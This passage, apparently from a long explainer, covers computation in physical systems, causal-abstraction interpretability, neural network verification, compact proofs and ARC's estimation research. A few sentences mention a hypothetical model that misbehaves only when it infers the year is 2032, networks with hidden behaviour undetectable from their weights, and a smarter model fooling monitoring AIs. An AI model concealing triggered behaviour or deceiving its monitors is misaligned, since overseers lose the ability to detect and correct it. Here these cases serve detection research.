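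A drawback of this reply is that an ordinary half adder and Shagrir's pair of gates would perform different computations even if people used both to add. Fresco and colleagues object that an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one would also differ in what they compute, as would two electrical gates that work at different voltages. Dewhurst admits that the argument might imply that no two physical systems ever perform the same computation, and suggests that one solution is to let experts in each field say which physical differences matter. *Teleofunction in the Service of Computational Individuation* proposes a middle position that considers features outside the component but doesn't require its states to represent anything.

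All sides accept the same tables of voltages, so for a single gate they disagree only about description. In a brain, the choice of description can lead to testable claims. Fresco and colleagues describe a box that outputs the sum of its two inputs. The box adds if its inputs stand for ordinary numbers, but multiplies if they stand for logarithms. They argue that the locust neuron that detects approaching objects is a real case. Anyone who says the neuron multiplies should be able to show that its inputs are logarithms and that a later step reverses the logarithm.

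### Kripke's adding machine

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke invented an operation called "quus". For two numbers x and y, it gives x + y if both are below 57, and 5 otherwise. If someone has only ever added numbers below 57, their answers fit both addition and quus, so we can't tell from those answers which operation they meant.

Kripke considered whether a machine could settle the matter and gave three reasons why it couldn't. A program is a text that people could interpret in more than one way. A physical machine can handle only finitely many numbers, while addition covers infinitely many. Machines also break down, for example when a gear slips or a wire melts, and whether this counts as an error depends on what the designer intended.

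A chip's netlist determines its output for 68 and 57 whether or not anyone has tried them. Addition and quus give different outputs for that pair, and a formal proof from the netlist can rule out quus for every pair of numbers that fits the chip's inputs. The proof can't extend to larger numbers, because the chip has no way to receive them.

Kripke's point about errors still applies to the faulty Pentium. The chip does exactly what its division table makes it do, and one could say that it correctly computes a function slightly different from division. The 16 wrong entries are mistakes only because Intel specified that the chip should divide.

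### Rocks, walls and word processors

If people can choose how to group and name physical states, perhaps they can find any computation in any object. Shagrir's *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* cites two versions of this claim. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, an abstract machine with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. John Searle argued in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented WordStar, an early word processor.

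Putnam's method can be illustrated with a rock and a machine that alternates between states A and B. The rock's exact physical state is always changing, so its states at four successive moments, r<sub>1</sub>, r<sub>2</sub>, r<sub>3</sub> and r<sub>4</sub>, are all different. If A is defined as "r<sub>1</sub> or r<sub>3</sub>" and B as "r<sub>2</sub> or r<sub>4</sub>", the rock goes through A, B, A and B, just as the machine would.

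Chalmers (1996) replies in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* that Putnam's argument fails because implementing a computation also requires that the system would have behaved correctly in situations that didn't occur. Its parts must correspond to the parts of the computation and affect each other in the same way. Someone could match a rock's states to the values of all eight gates during 3 × 3, but the rock has no part that stands for the input bit a<sub>1</sub>, so nothing in it would change the result correctly if that bit were 0.

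*Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) mentions further arguments that a mapping can match even these "what if" conditions if states can be defined as arbitrary lists joined by "or". Fresco and colleagues reject such arbitrary definitions because they regard the choice of physical states as a scientific hypothesis about the system.

Putnam's mapping is useless for prediction because someone must already know the machine's sequence of states to decide which of the rock's states belong to A. They couldn't use the rock to find a product they didn't know, whereas they could use the eight-gate circuit once they had fixed the meaning of its input and output wires.

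### No function in structure

In the 1980s Johan de Kleer and John Seely Brown, of Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted programs to work out what a device does from its parts. They required that the description of a part not presuppose how the whole device works, a principle they called "no function in structure". Murdock (1997) lists this principle in a summary of de Kleer's paper *How Circuits Work*, which also describes EQUAL, a program that derived a circuit's possible outputs from a description of its structure.

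The statement "current flows through a closed switch" breaks the rule because it holds only if the rest of the circuit can supply a current. It is true of a typical light switch, but not if a second switch in the same loop is open. A better description is that a closed switch has no voltage difference between its two ends, which is true in any circuit.

The label "carry" for gate g6 in the multiplier breaks the rule in the same way. The gate has the same truth table wherever it is placed, but its output is a carry only because of the gates around it. The name "Donkey Kong transistors" for parts of the 6502 processor is a more serious example, because it presents the result of one experiment as a property of the transistors.

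Whether a description follows this principle can affect predictions. A gate's truth table remains correct when an engineer moves the gate to another circuit, but a description of its role may not. Similarly, a neuron in a language model has the same weights and ReLU for every input, while a label such as "detects quotation marks" depends on the texts that researchers happened to study and may fail on others.

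### Testing an algorithm by swapping activations

Researchers can set any activation in a trained network to any value and observe the effect, so they can test the kind of "what if" condition that Chalmers requires. Causal abstraction is a theory of what such tests should show if a network carries out a proposed algorithm.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) uses a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or neither does. One possible algorithm checks whether the left pair matches and whether the right pair matches, then compares the two results.

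Suppose the network receives the objects A, A, B, C. The left pair matches and the right pair doesn't, so the answer is "no". In a second run it receives D, E, F, F, where the left pair doesn't match. A researcher then repeats the first run, but replaces the activations thought to hold the result for the left pair with those from the second run. With this replacement, the algorithm counts neither pair as matching, so the answer should change to "yes". Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

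If the result for the left pair is spread over many neurons, researchers use an alignment map, which reversibly rewrites a layer's activations as a new list of numbers. They swap some of these numbers and convert the list back into activations. Geiger and colleagues report that in one network trained on this task, no group of neurons matched the algorithm, but rotating the space of activations was enough to reveal a match.

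### Thousands of explanations for one XOR

Many different explanations may still get a perfect score on such tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained very small networks to compute XOR. One had two inputs, two layers of three neurons and one output, so they could examine every possible part of it. They tried two ways of finding an explanation.

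The first way was to look for parts of the network that compute XOR by themselves, then read each neuron in them as a logic gate. XOR can be built from simpler gates in several ways, for example as "x or y, but not both" or as "x without y, or y without x". A reading passed if every neuron's activations fell into separate ranges that matched its gate's zeros and ones. The second way was to start with an algorithm and look for neurons that passed every swapping test.

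| Search in one network | Number found |
|---|---|
| Parts that compute XOR by themselves | 85 |
| Readings of those parts as logic gates | 45,543, or about 536 per part |
| Places where one of two proposed algorithms passes every swapping test | 159 |

Both proposed algorithms passed somewhere in the network. The counts exclude explanations that differ only by swapping 0 and 1, because Méloux and colleagues always assign 1 to the larger activations.

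Larger networks had more explanations. As the layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of gate readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches for proposed algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one gate reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. The counts are underestimates because the researchers left out the largest parts of each network.

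XOR has only four input pairs, so a harder task might rule out more explanations. Networks that learned several gates at once did have fewer explanations, though there was no clear further drop after four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working parts in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may be different, but argue that somebody would have to show why.

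They also ask whether it matters that several explanations fit. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics describe the world differently but predict the same results. If an explanation lets people predict and control a network, they may not need it to be the only one. But some of the rival explanations of XOR probably make different predictions. Each of the 85 parts can compute XOR alone, though that doesn't show which of them the whole network relies on. If it relies on a particular part, removing neurons outside that part should have little effect, which people can test.

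### Any network, any algorithm

An alignment map can be more complicated than a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that with no limit on the map, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as all texts can.
- Different inputs always produce different activations in every layer.
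- Every layer has some activations that lead to each possible output.
- The network is large enough, and its layers come in a suitable order, to hold the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

By the second assumption, the activations always contain enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can therefore compute what the algorithm would do with that input and, by the third assumption, select activations that produce the required answer. The map then performs the computation that the network is supposed to perform. Geiger and colleagues point out that this is a stronger version of Putnam's argument about rocks, because it still holds when the system is required to respond correctly to changes.

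The experiments went beyond the theorem by including networks that could not do the task. In one task, a sentence introduces two people, one of them gives something away, and the language model must name the recipient. The largest model tested, with 410 million weights, began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps. Yet with a complicated map, the proposed algorithm matched the model almost perfectly at every stage, even before training, when the model's weights were random.

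### Restricting the map

One remedy is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. In the 410-million-weight model, the match with a linear map improved roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. But Sutter and colleagues could give no principled reason to prefer linear maps, and some networks seem to store information in other ways.

Linear maps can also mislead, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues found in *Parasite Features* (November 2026). They studied how Llama3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers. Results on a benchmark for interpretability methods had suggested that the model might store whether the last digits produce a carry. If so, copying "no carry" from 18 + 11 into a sum that has a carry, for example 27 + 64, should change that sum's answer from 91 to 81.

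Searches using only rotations had not found such a carry. The swaps worked with a slightly more flexible linear map, but the evidence suggests that this map had joined two unrelated directions in the space of activations. One direction separates sums with a carry from sums without one, and moving along the other raises or lowers the answer by ten. The map converted differences along the first direction into shifts along the second, although the model itself may never connect them.

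Removing both directions only lowered the model's accuracy on the sums from 99.1% to 98.8%. Models can sometimes compensate for a missing part, so this result isn't conclusive. But the same method could also use the carry to change answers by amounts other than ten, which a real carry would never do. The researchers proved that linear maps can create such false features whenever two suitable directions exist, and that rotations can too under stricter conditions.

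They also tested a language model on a feature that models are known to use, whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. For this feature, the direction that separated the inputs could also be the one that changed the output. Checking whether the same direction does both is one way to tell a real feature from a false one.

### Simplicity and new inputs

Preferring simpler explanations also helps only in part. Random networks needed complicated maps, while simpler maps were enough as training went on, so a match through a simple map is better evidence. But researchers haven't agreed on how much accuracy to give up for a simpler map. Simplicity didn't single out one explanation in the XOR networks, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a different algorithm.

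New inputs are a stricter test. When Sutter and colleagues used one set of names to find the map and another to test it, the match largely disappeared, apparently because the complicated map had learned facts about the particular names. An explanation that holds only for the examples used to find it can't predict what the network will do with others.

Geiger and colleagues accept that an unrestricted map can show that a network implements an algorithm, but deny that this always explains the network's behaviour. They imagine a child who has learned the task with two pairs of objects, using shapes and faces. If the child compares the two objects in each pair, they should also manage pairs of arrows, provided they can tell an up arrow from a down arrow. An explanation that only fits the original shapes and faces gives no reason to expect this. They report that locating an algorithm's steps in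 language models with linear maps has helped to predict the models' answers to altered versions of a task.

The best explanation may also depend on what we want to predict. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that follows the algorithm for comparing pairs except on one input, where it gives the wrong answer. A more complicated algorithm that includes this exception predicts the network's present outputs perfectly. The simpler algorithm mispredicts the output for that one input, but it may better predict what the network will do after further training, if the training corrects the mistake.

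## Predictions and guarantees from a network's weights

Someone who can't explain how a trained network works may still want a guarantee that it never does a particular thing, or an estimate of how often it does. Testing can't provide the guarantee, and estimating how often a rare behavior occurs takes a huge number of test inputs, so researchers have tried to get both from the weights.

### Bounding every input at once

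Neural network verification uses formal verification to prove properties of networks. A typical property concerns a single photograph, for example that it keeps the label "stop sign" if no pixel's brightness changes by more than 1%. There are far too many such changes to test, so a verification program calculates with ranges of values instead. The simplest method, interval bounds, starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest value each unit could take. If the lowest possible score for "stop sign" is above the highest possible score for every other label, the property holds.

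The half adder built from ReLU units is small enough to verify by hand. Its two hidden units are h<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x + y) and h<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x + y − 1), and its sum bit is ReLU(h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub>). Suppose x should be 1 and y should be 0, but noise can shift each by up to 0.1. The sum bit should then stay above 0.5, so that it still counts as a 1.

With this noise, x + y lies between 0.8 and 1.2. Interval bounds combine the lowest h<sub>1</sub>, 0.8, with the highest h<sub>2</sub>, 0.2, giving a lower bound of 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 for the sum bit. A value of 0.4 would break the property, but no input produces it, because the lowest h<sub>1</sub> requires x + y = 0.8 and the highest h<sub>2</sub> requires x + y = 1.2.

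The usual remedy is branching. The program considers separately the inputs that leave h<sub>2</sub> at zero and those that switch it on.

| Case | x + y | h<sub>1</sub> | h<sub>2</sub> | h<sub>1</sub> − 2h<sub>2</sub> |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No branching | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.4 to 1.2 |
| h<sub>2</sub> off | 0.8 to 1 | 0.8 to 1 | 0 | 0.8 to 1 |
| h<sub>2</sub> on | 1 to 1.2 | 1 to 1.2 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.6 to 1.2 |

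The sum bit is above 0.5 in both cases, which proves the property for infinitely many inputs. A program that keeps formulas as well as ranges can prove a tighter bound. When h<sub>2</sub> is on, the sum bit equals 2 − (x + y), so it never falls below 0.8.

Each unit that could be on or off can double the number of cases, so 50 such units could give 2<sup>50</sup> cases, about a million billion. In 2017 a group led by Guy Katz presented Reluplex, which adapted a standard method for solving linear inequalities to ReLUs and put off splitting the problem into cases for as long as possible. The group tested it on 45 networks from a prototype system that warns drones of collisions. Each network had 300 ReLU units and five inputs, including the distance to the other aircraft. The group also proved that the general problem is NP-complete.

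Newer programs bound each unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers, which partly tracks how the units depend on the same inputs. An annual competition, VNN-COMP, has compared these programs since 2020, and one called α,β-CROWN had the best overall score every year from 2021 to 2025. The 2022 competition included VGG-16, an image classifier with about 138 million weights. The number of weights is a poor guide to difficulty, though, because even in a large network, most units are definitely on or off if the range of inputs is small enough.

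All these programs need somebody to write down the property, such as the limits of 0.1 and 0.5 for the half adder. Aviation experts could say what a collision warning should do when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. But nobody can write a formula for which arrangements of pixels show a cat, let alone for which replies to a question are helpful. The stop sign property avoids this difficulty by comparing the network's outputs only with each other, so a network that labelled every picture "stop sign" would satisfy it.

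### Shorter proofs from better explanations

Most verification work proves local properties like this one and uses little knowledge of how the particular network computes its answer. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead tried to prove how accurate a network is over all its inputs, using an explanation of its mechanism to shorten the proof. They trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, a task with an exact specification. On average, the networks got 99.92% of the 16.8 million possible inputs right.

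Each network has a single attention head, which gives a number about 3.4 times as much attention as a number that is smaller by one. The largest number therefore usually gets most of the attention. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output.

A proof in this study is a calculation on the weights that gives a percentage, together with a mathematical argument that the network's true accuracy can't be lower. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations in the calculation. They devised 102 kinds of proof, including these:

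| What the proof does | Operations | Accuracy guaranteed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 2<sup>47</sup> | 99.9% |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 2<sup>25</sup> | 95.3% |
| Also bounds parts of the network separately, so that it only has to go through pairs of numbers | 2<sup>21</sup> | 70.2% |
| Also replaces two tables of weights with simpler ones | 2<sup>21</sup> | 61.0% |

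The proof only has to check inputs with at most three different numbers, because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right on every simpler input made from the same numbers, with the same largest number and the same last one, it must also be right on the original input. Checking only these inputs makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points.

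The shorter proofs give weaker guarantees because they add up worst cases that can't occur together, just as interval bounds did for the half adder. Suppose a score is f(x, y) + g(y, z), and a proof can check every combination of two variables but not of three. If it finds the lowest f and the lowest g separately, y can have a different value in each. But if g hardly depends on z, the proof can average g over z, add that average to f, find the lowest total, and bound only the small remainder separately. Without this step, the 70.2% in the table falls to 34.9%. A prover needs to understand the network to know which quantities hardly vary.

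An explanation that fits the network more closely also gives a better guarantee. Some of the proofs treat attention as depending on a single pattern, the size of the number. The more this pattern dominated in a network, the higher the accuracy that proofs of this kind could guarantee, although the relationship was loose. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a general way to grade explanations. It describes a program that takes the weights and any proposed explanation and returns a worst-case bound. A good explanation should give a tighter bound that takes less computation.

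Gross and colleagues repeated their method on 604 more networks with other numbers of inputs, but all of them were small and had no MLP layers. They also found an obstacle that could grow with network size. The table that sets how much attention each number receives is a product of several tables of weights, each of which is close to a simple approximation. A proof that approximates these tables one by one has to allow for the small errors combining in the worst possible way, so its error bound is orders of magnitude larger than the real error and too loose to guarantee anything. The errors don't combine this way in practice, but there may be no short way to prove it. Gross and colleagues suggest settling for estimates of what typically happens.

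### Predicting an average without sampling

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit that funded their study, is working on such estimates. It is mainly concerned with rare, disastrous outputs from AI systems. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that behaves well unless it infers that the year is 2032. Testers might never produce a document that triggers this inference, but the check for the year would still be somewhere in the model's weights.

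Eric (2025), in *ARC progress update*, gives an example of how knowing a network's internal structure could reduce the number of samples needed to estimate the probability of a rare event. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of all three is 10<sup>−18</sup>, so a tester would need around 10<sup>18</sup> samples to observe the catastrophe. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate the probability of each from roughly a million samples and multiply the results.

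ARC's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network, some explanation would let a program estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as sampling could in the same time. The explanation would be about as large as the network or smaller. The program must be "mechanistic", which roughly means that it deduces its estimate from the network's structure, though ARC has not defined the term exactly. If such a program ran the network on a hundred inputs, it would take those results into account but wouldn't assume that other inputs behave similarly.

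The explanation can be as incomprehensible to people as the weights are, which is a big difference from most interpretability research. An explanation could simply contain the right average, so to close this loophole Eric also requires it to help with randomly chosen questions about the network.

ARC began with networks whose weights are random, as they are before training. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate such a network's average output when its inputs are random numbers from a bell curve. They follow the distribution of values from layer to layer, whereas sampling would run the network on many inputs and average the results.

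A very small network shows how this works and where it goes wrong. Let x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> be independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the output be

ReLU(u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub>), with u<sub>1</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>1</sub>) and u<sub>2</sub> = ReLU(x<sub>2</sub>).

Each u has mean 0.40 and variance 0.34, so the difference u<sub>1</sub> − u<sub>2</sub> has mean 0 and variance 0.68. A bell curve with that mean and variance would give an average output of √0.68/√(2π), or 0.33, but the true average is 0.28. The estimate is too high because the difference doesn't follow a bell curve. The difference is exactly 0 whenever both inputs are negative, which happens a quarter of the time.

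In a wide network, each sum has hundreds of terms instead of two, so its distribution is much closer to a bell curve. The method corrects for the remaining difference by tracking quantities called cumulants. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order ones are the variances and covariances. Those of third and higher order are all zero for a bell curve, so they measure how far the real distribution departs from one. When the method tracks cumulants up to order K in a network with n units per layer, its mean squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/n<sup>K</sup>.

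Sampling takes time proportional to n<sup>2</sup>/ε<sup>2</sup> to reach a mean squared error of ε<sup>2</sup>. Wu and colleagues proved that their best method takes time proportional to n/ε<sup>2</sup>, which is faster by a factor of n. The theorem assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough error target and polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, but in experiments the method also worked for ReLU networks. With 256 units per layer and the same amount of computation, it beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 for two hidden layers and 10 to 100 for four. With eight layers, the fourth-order version did worse than sampling.

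The method did especially well on rare events. Using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples, it estimated the probability of events around a hundred times too rare to show up in that many samples, with a typical error below 30%. These comparisons count arithmetic operations; in running time, the method is often slower than sampling because ARC has not optimised its software.

### What training changes

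The theorem bounds the average error over random networks, so it offers no guarantee for any particular one. Training also creates the kind of structure that the method leaves out. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* explains that specific higher-order departures from the bell curve can become very important in a trained network. Tracking all of them would take too much computation, so ARC hopes to give the program "advice" about which ones to track and to update that advice after every training step. ARC compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and the updating to the inductive step, which it doesn't yet have.

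Wu and colleagues expect to need access to the training process for trained networks, and a similar record for networks built to deceive. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved that a network can have hidden behaviour that no feasible inspection of its finished weights would reveal, which supports this expectation.

An earlier ARC experiment used trained language models with one to four layers and estimated the probability that a model's top answer would be a particular unlikely word. Hilton reports that a method based on the model's internal values did better than plain sampling but worse than a refined form of sampling, which favors inputs likely to produce the word and then corrects for that bias.

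The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also published *AlgZoo*, a set of much smaller trained networks for use as test cases, with between 8 and 1,408 weights. The largest one that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 weights. Its researchers put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 weights and did not succeed. The network in which Astra recognised Breakout has 17,253 weights, but the standards are very different, since ARC wants an explanation good enough to predict the network's accuracy and Astra only had to name a game.

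### A contest between formulas and sampling

In 2026 ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a public contest, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, with more than $150,000 in prizes. Entrants wrote programs that received the weights of a random ReLU network and estimated the average value of each unit in its last layer. They could use any method, including sampling. AIcrowd scored each program by its mean squared error, with a bonus for using less computation than permitted.

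| Round | Units per layer | Layers | Operations allowed per network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 6.8 × 10<sup>10</sup> |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10<sup>11</sup> |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10<sup>12</sup> |

In every round, the computing budget was enough to run the network on about 65,000 inputs. The organisers used around 15,000 times as much computation to produce the reference answers for Phase 1, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026).

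In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) "strongly" expected that the best possible methods would avoid sampling entirely. But most of the top entries in Phase 1 used some form of sampling, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026). This shows that formulas which win on shallow networks can lose on deep ones. It doesn't refute ARC's expectation, which was about the best possible methods rather than the best that entrants would find in six weeks.

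The formulas become less accurate in deeper networks because each layer passes on the error in the estimated averages almost unchanged and adds its own. *A technique census of Phase 1*, a participant's survey of the published entries, reports that the gain from ARC's third-order method fell from 46-fold at 4 layers to 1.3-fold at 32.

Sampling could also be improved. Doubling the input to one of these networks doubles its output, so a program can average over the length of the input exactly and only has to sample its direction. Several teams replaced random directions with a fixed set of 66,048 directions that mathematicians had designed to be spread very evenly. The entrant jamesrahenry compared formulas with plain sampling at many network sizes and found them almost exactly equal at 256 units per layer and 32 layers. Formulas stayed ahead of sampling to greater depths in wider networks,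 up to about 24 layers with 64 units per layer and beyond 48 layers with 1,024.

The organisers made the Phase 2 networks wider and shallower to give formulas a better chance, and formulas did better. In September, *Everything we tried*, by 504aldo, reported that they were beating sampling about 200-fold. 504aldo's program ranked tenth of 139 on the public leaderboard and used a quarter of the allowed computation. Submissions closed on 17 October, but the public scores are not the final result because the prizes depend on a separate run with networks that no entrant has seen.

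ARC's original third-order method would have needed 3.7 times the Phase 2 budget. 504aldo brought it within that budget by storing its cumulants more compactly, and improved its accuracy by approximating part of the fourth-order correction as a multiple of the covariances, with one multiplier per layer. 504aldo fitted the multipliers to eight networks and doesn't know why the approximation works. Similarly, two teams in Phase 1 found that multiplying a formula's answers by about 0.992 cut its error to a third, but nobody has derived that number.

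Entrants fitted constants like these to other networks instead of deriving them, which makes it harder to say that a program deduces its answer from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered a separate prize for the best algorithmic idea, and its *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* say that ARC is less interested in methods that rely heavily on sampling or finely tuned constants.

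### Comparison with a multiplier

A proof that a circuit multiplies needs a specification, short exact descriptions of the circuit's parts, and algebra that combines those descriptions. Each method for neural networks has something similar but incomplete.

| | Specification | Parts with a short description | How the parts combine | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier proof | Output equals ab | Half and full adders | Surplus terms cancel exactly | Correct on every input |
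| Network verification | A property of outputs near one input | ReLUs that are definitely on or off | Ranges and branching | Proof, counterexample or no answer |
| Compact proof | The right answer for every input | Attention and copying | Worst-case bounds on everything else | A minimum accuracy |
| ARC's estimates | A quantity to average and a distribution of inputs | Cumulants of each layer | Formulas that leave out high orders | An estimate without a guarantee |

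ARC doesn't need a formula for the right answer, but it still needs a rule for which outputs to count. Eric proposes using other AI systems to detect catastrophes, and acknowledges that a model smarter than those systems could fool them.

Networks also lack an equivalent of the adder's rule 2c + s = x + y, which lets a verification program discard everything inside the adder without any error. A simplified description of part of a network always leaves out some of what that part computes. A compact proof has to assume that the resulting errors combine in the worst way, which usually makes the guarantee too weak. ARC's method assumes that the errors are mostly unrelated. That is reasonable for random weights but may not hold for trained ones, because training selects weights that work well together.
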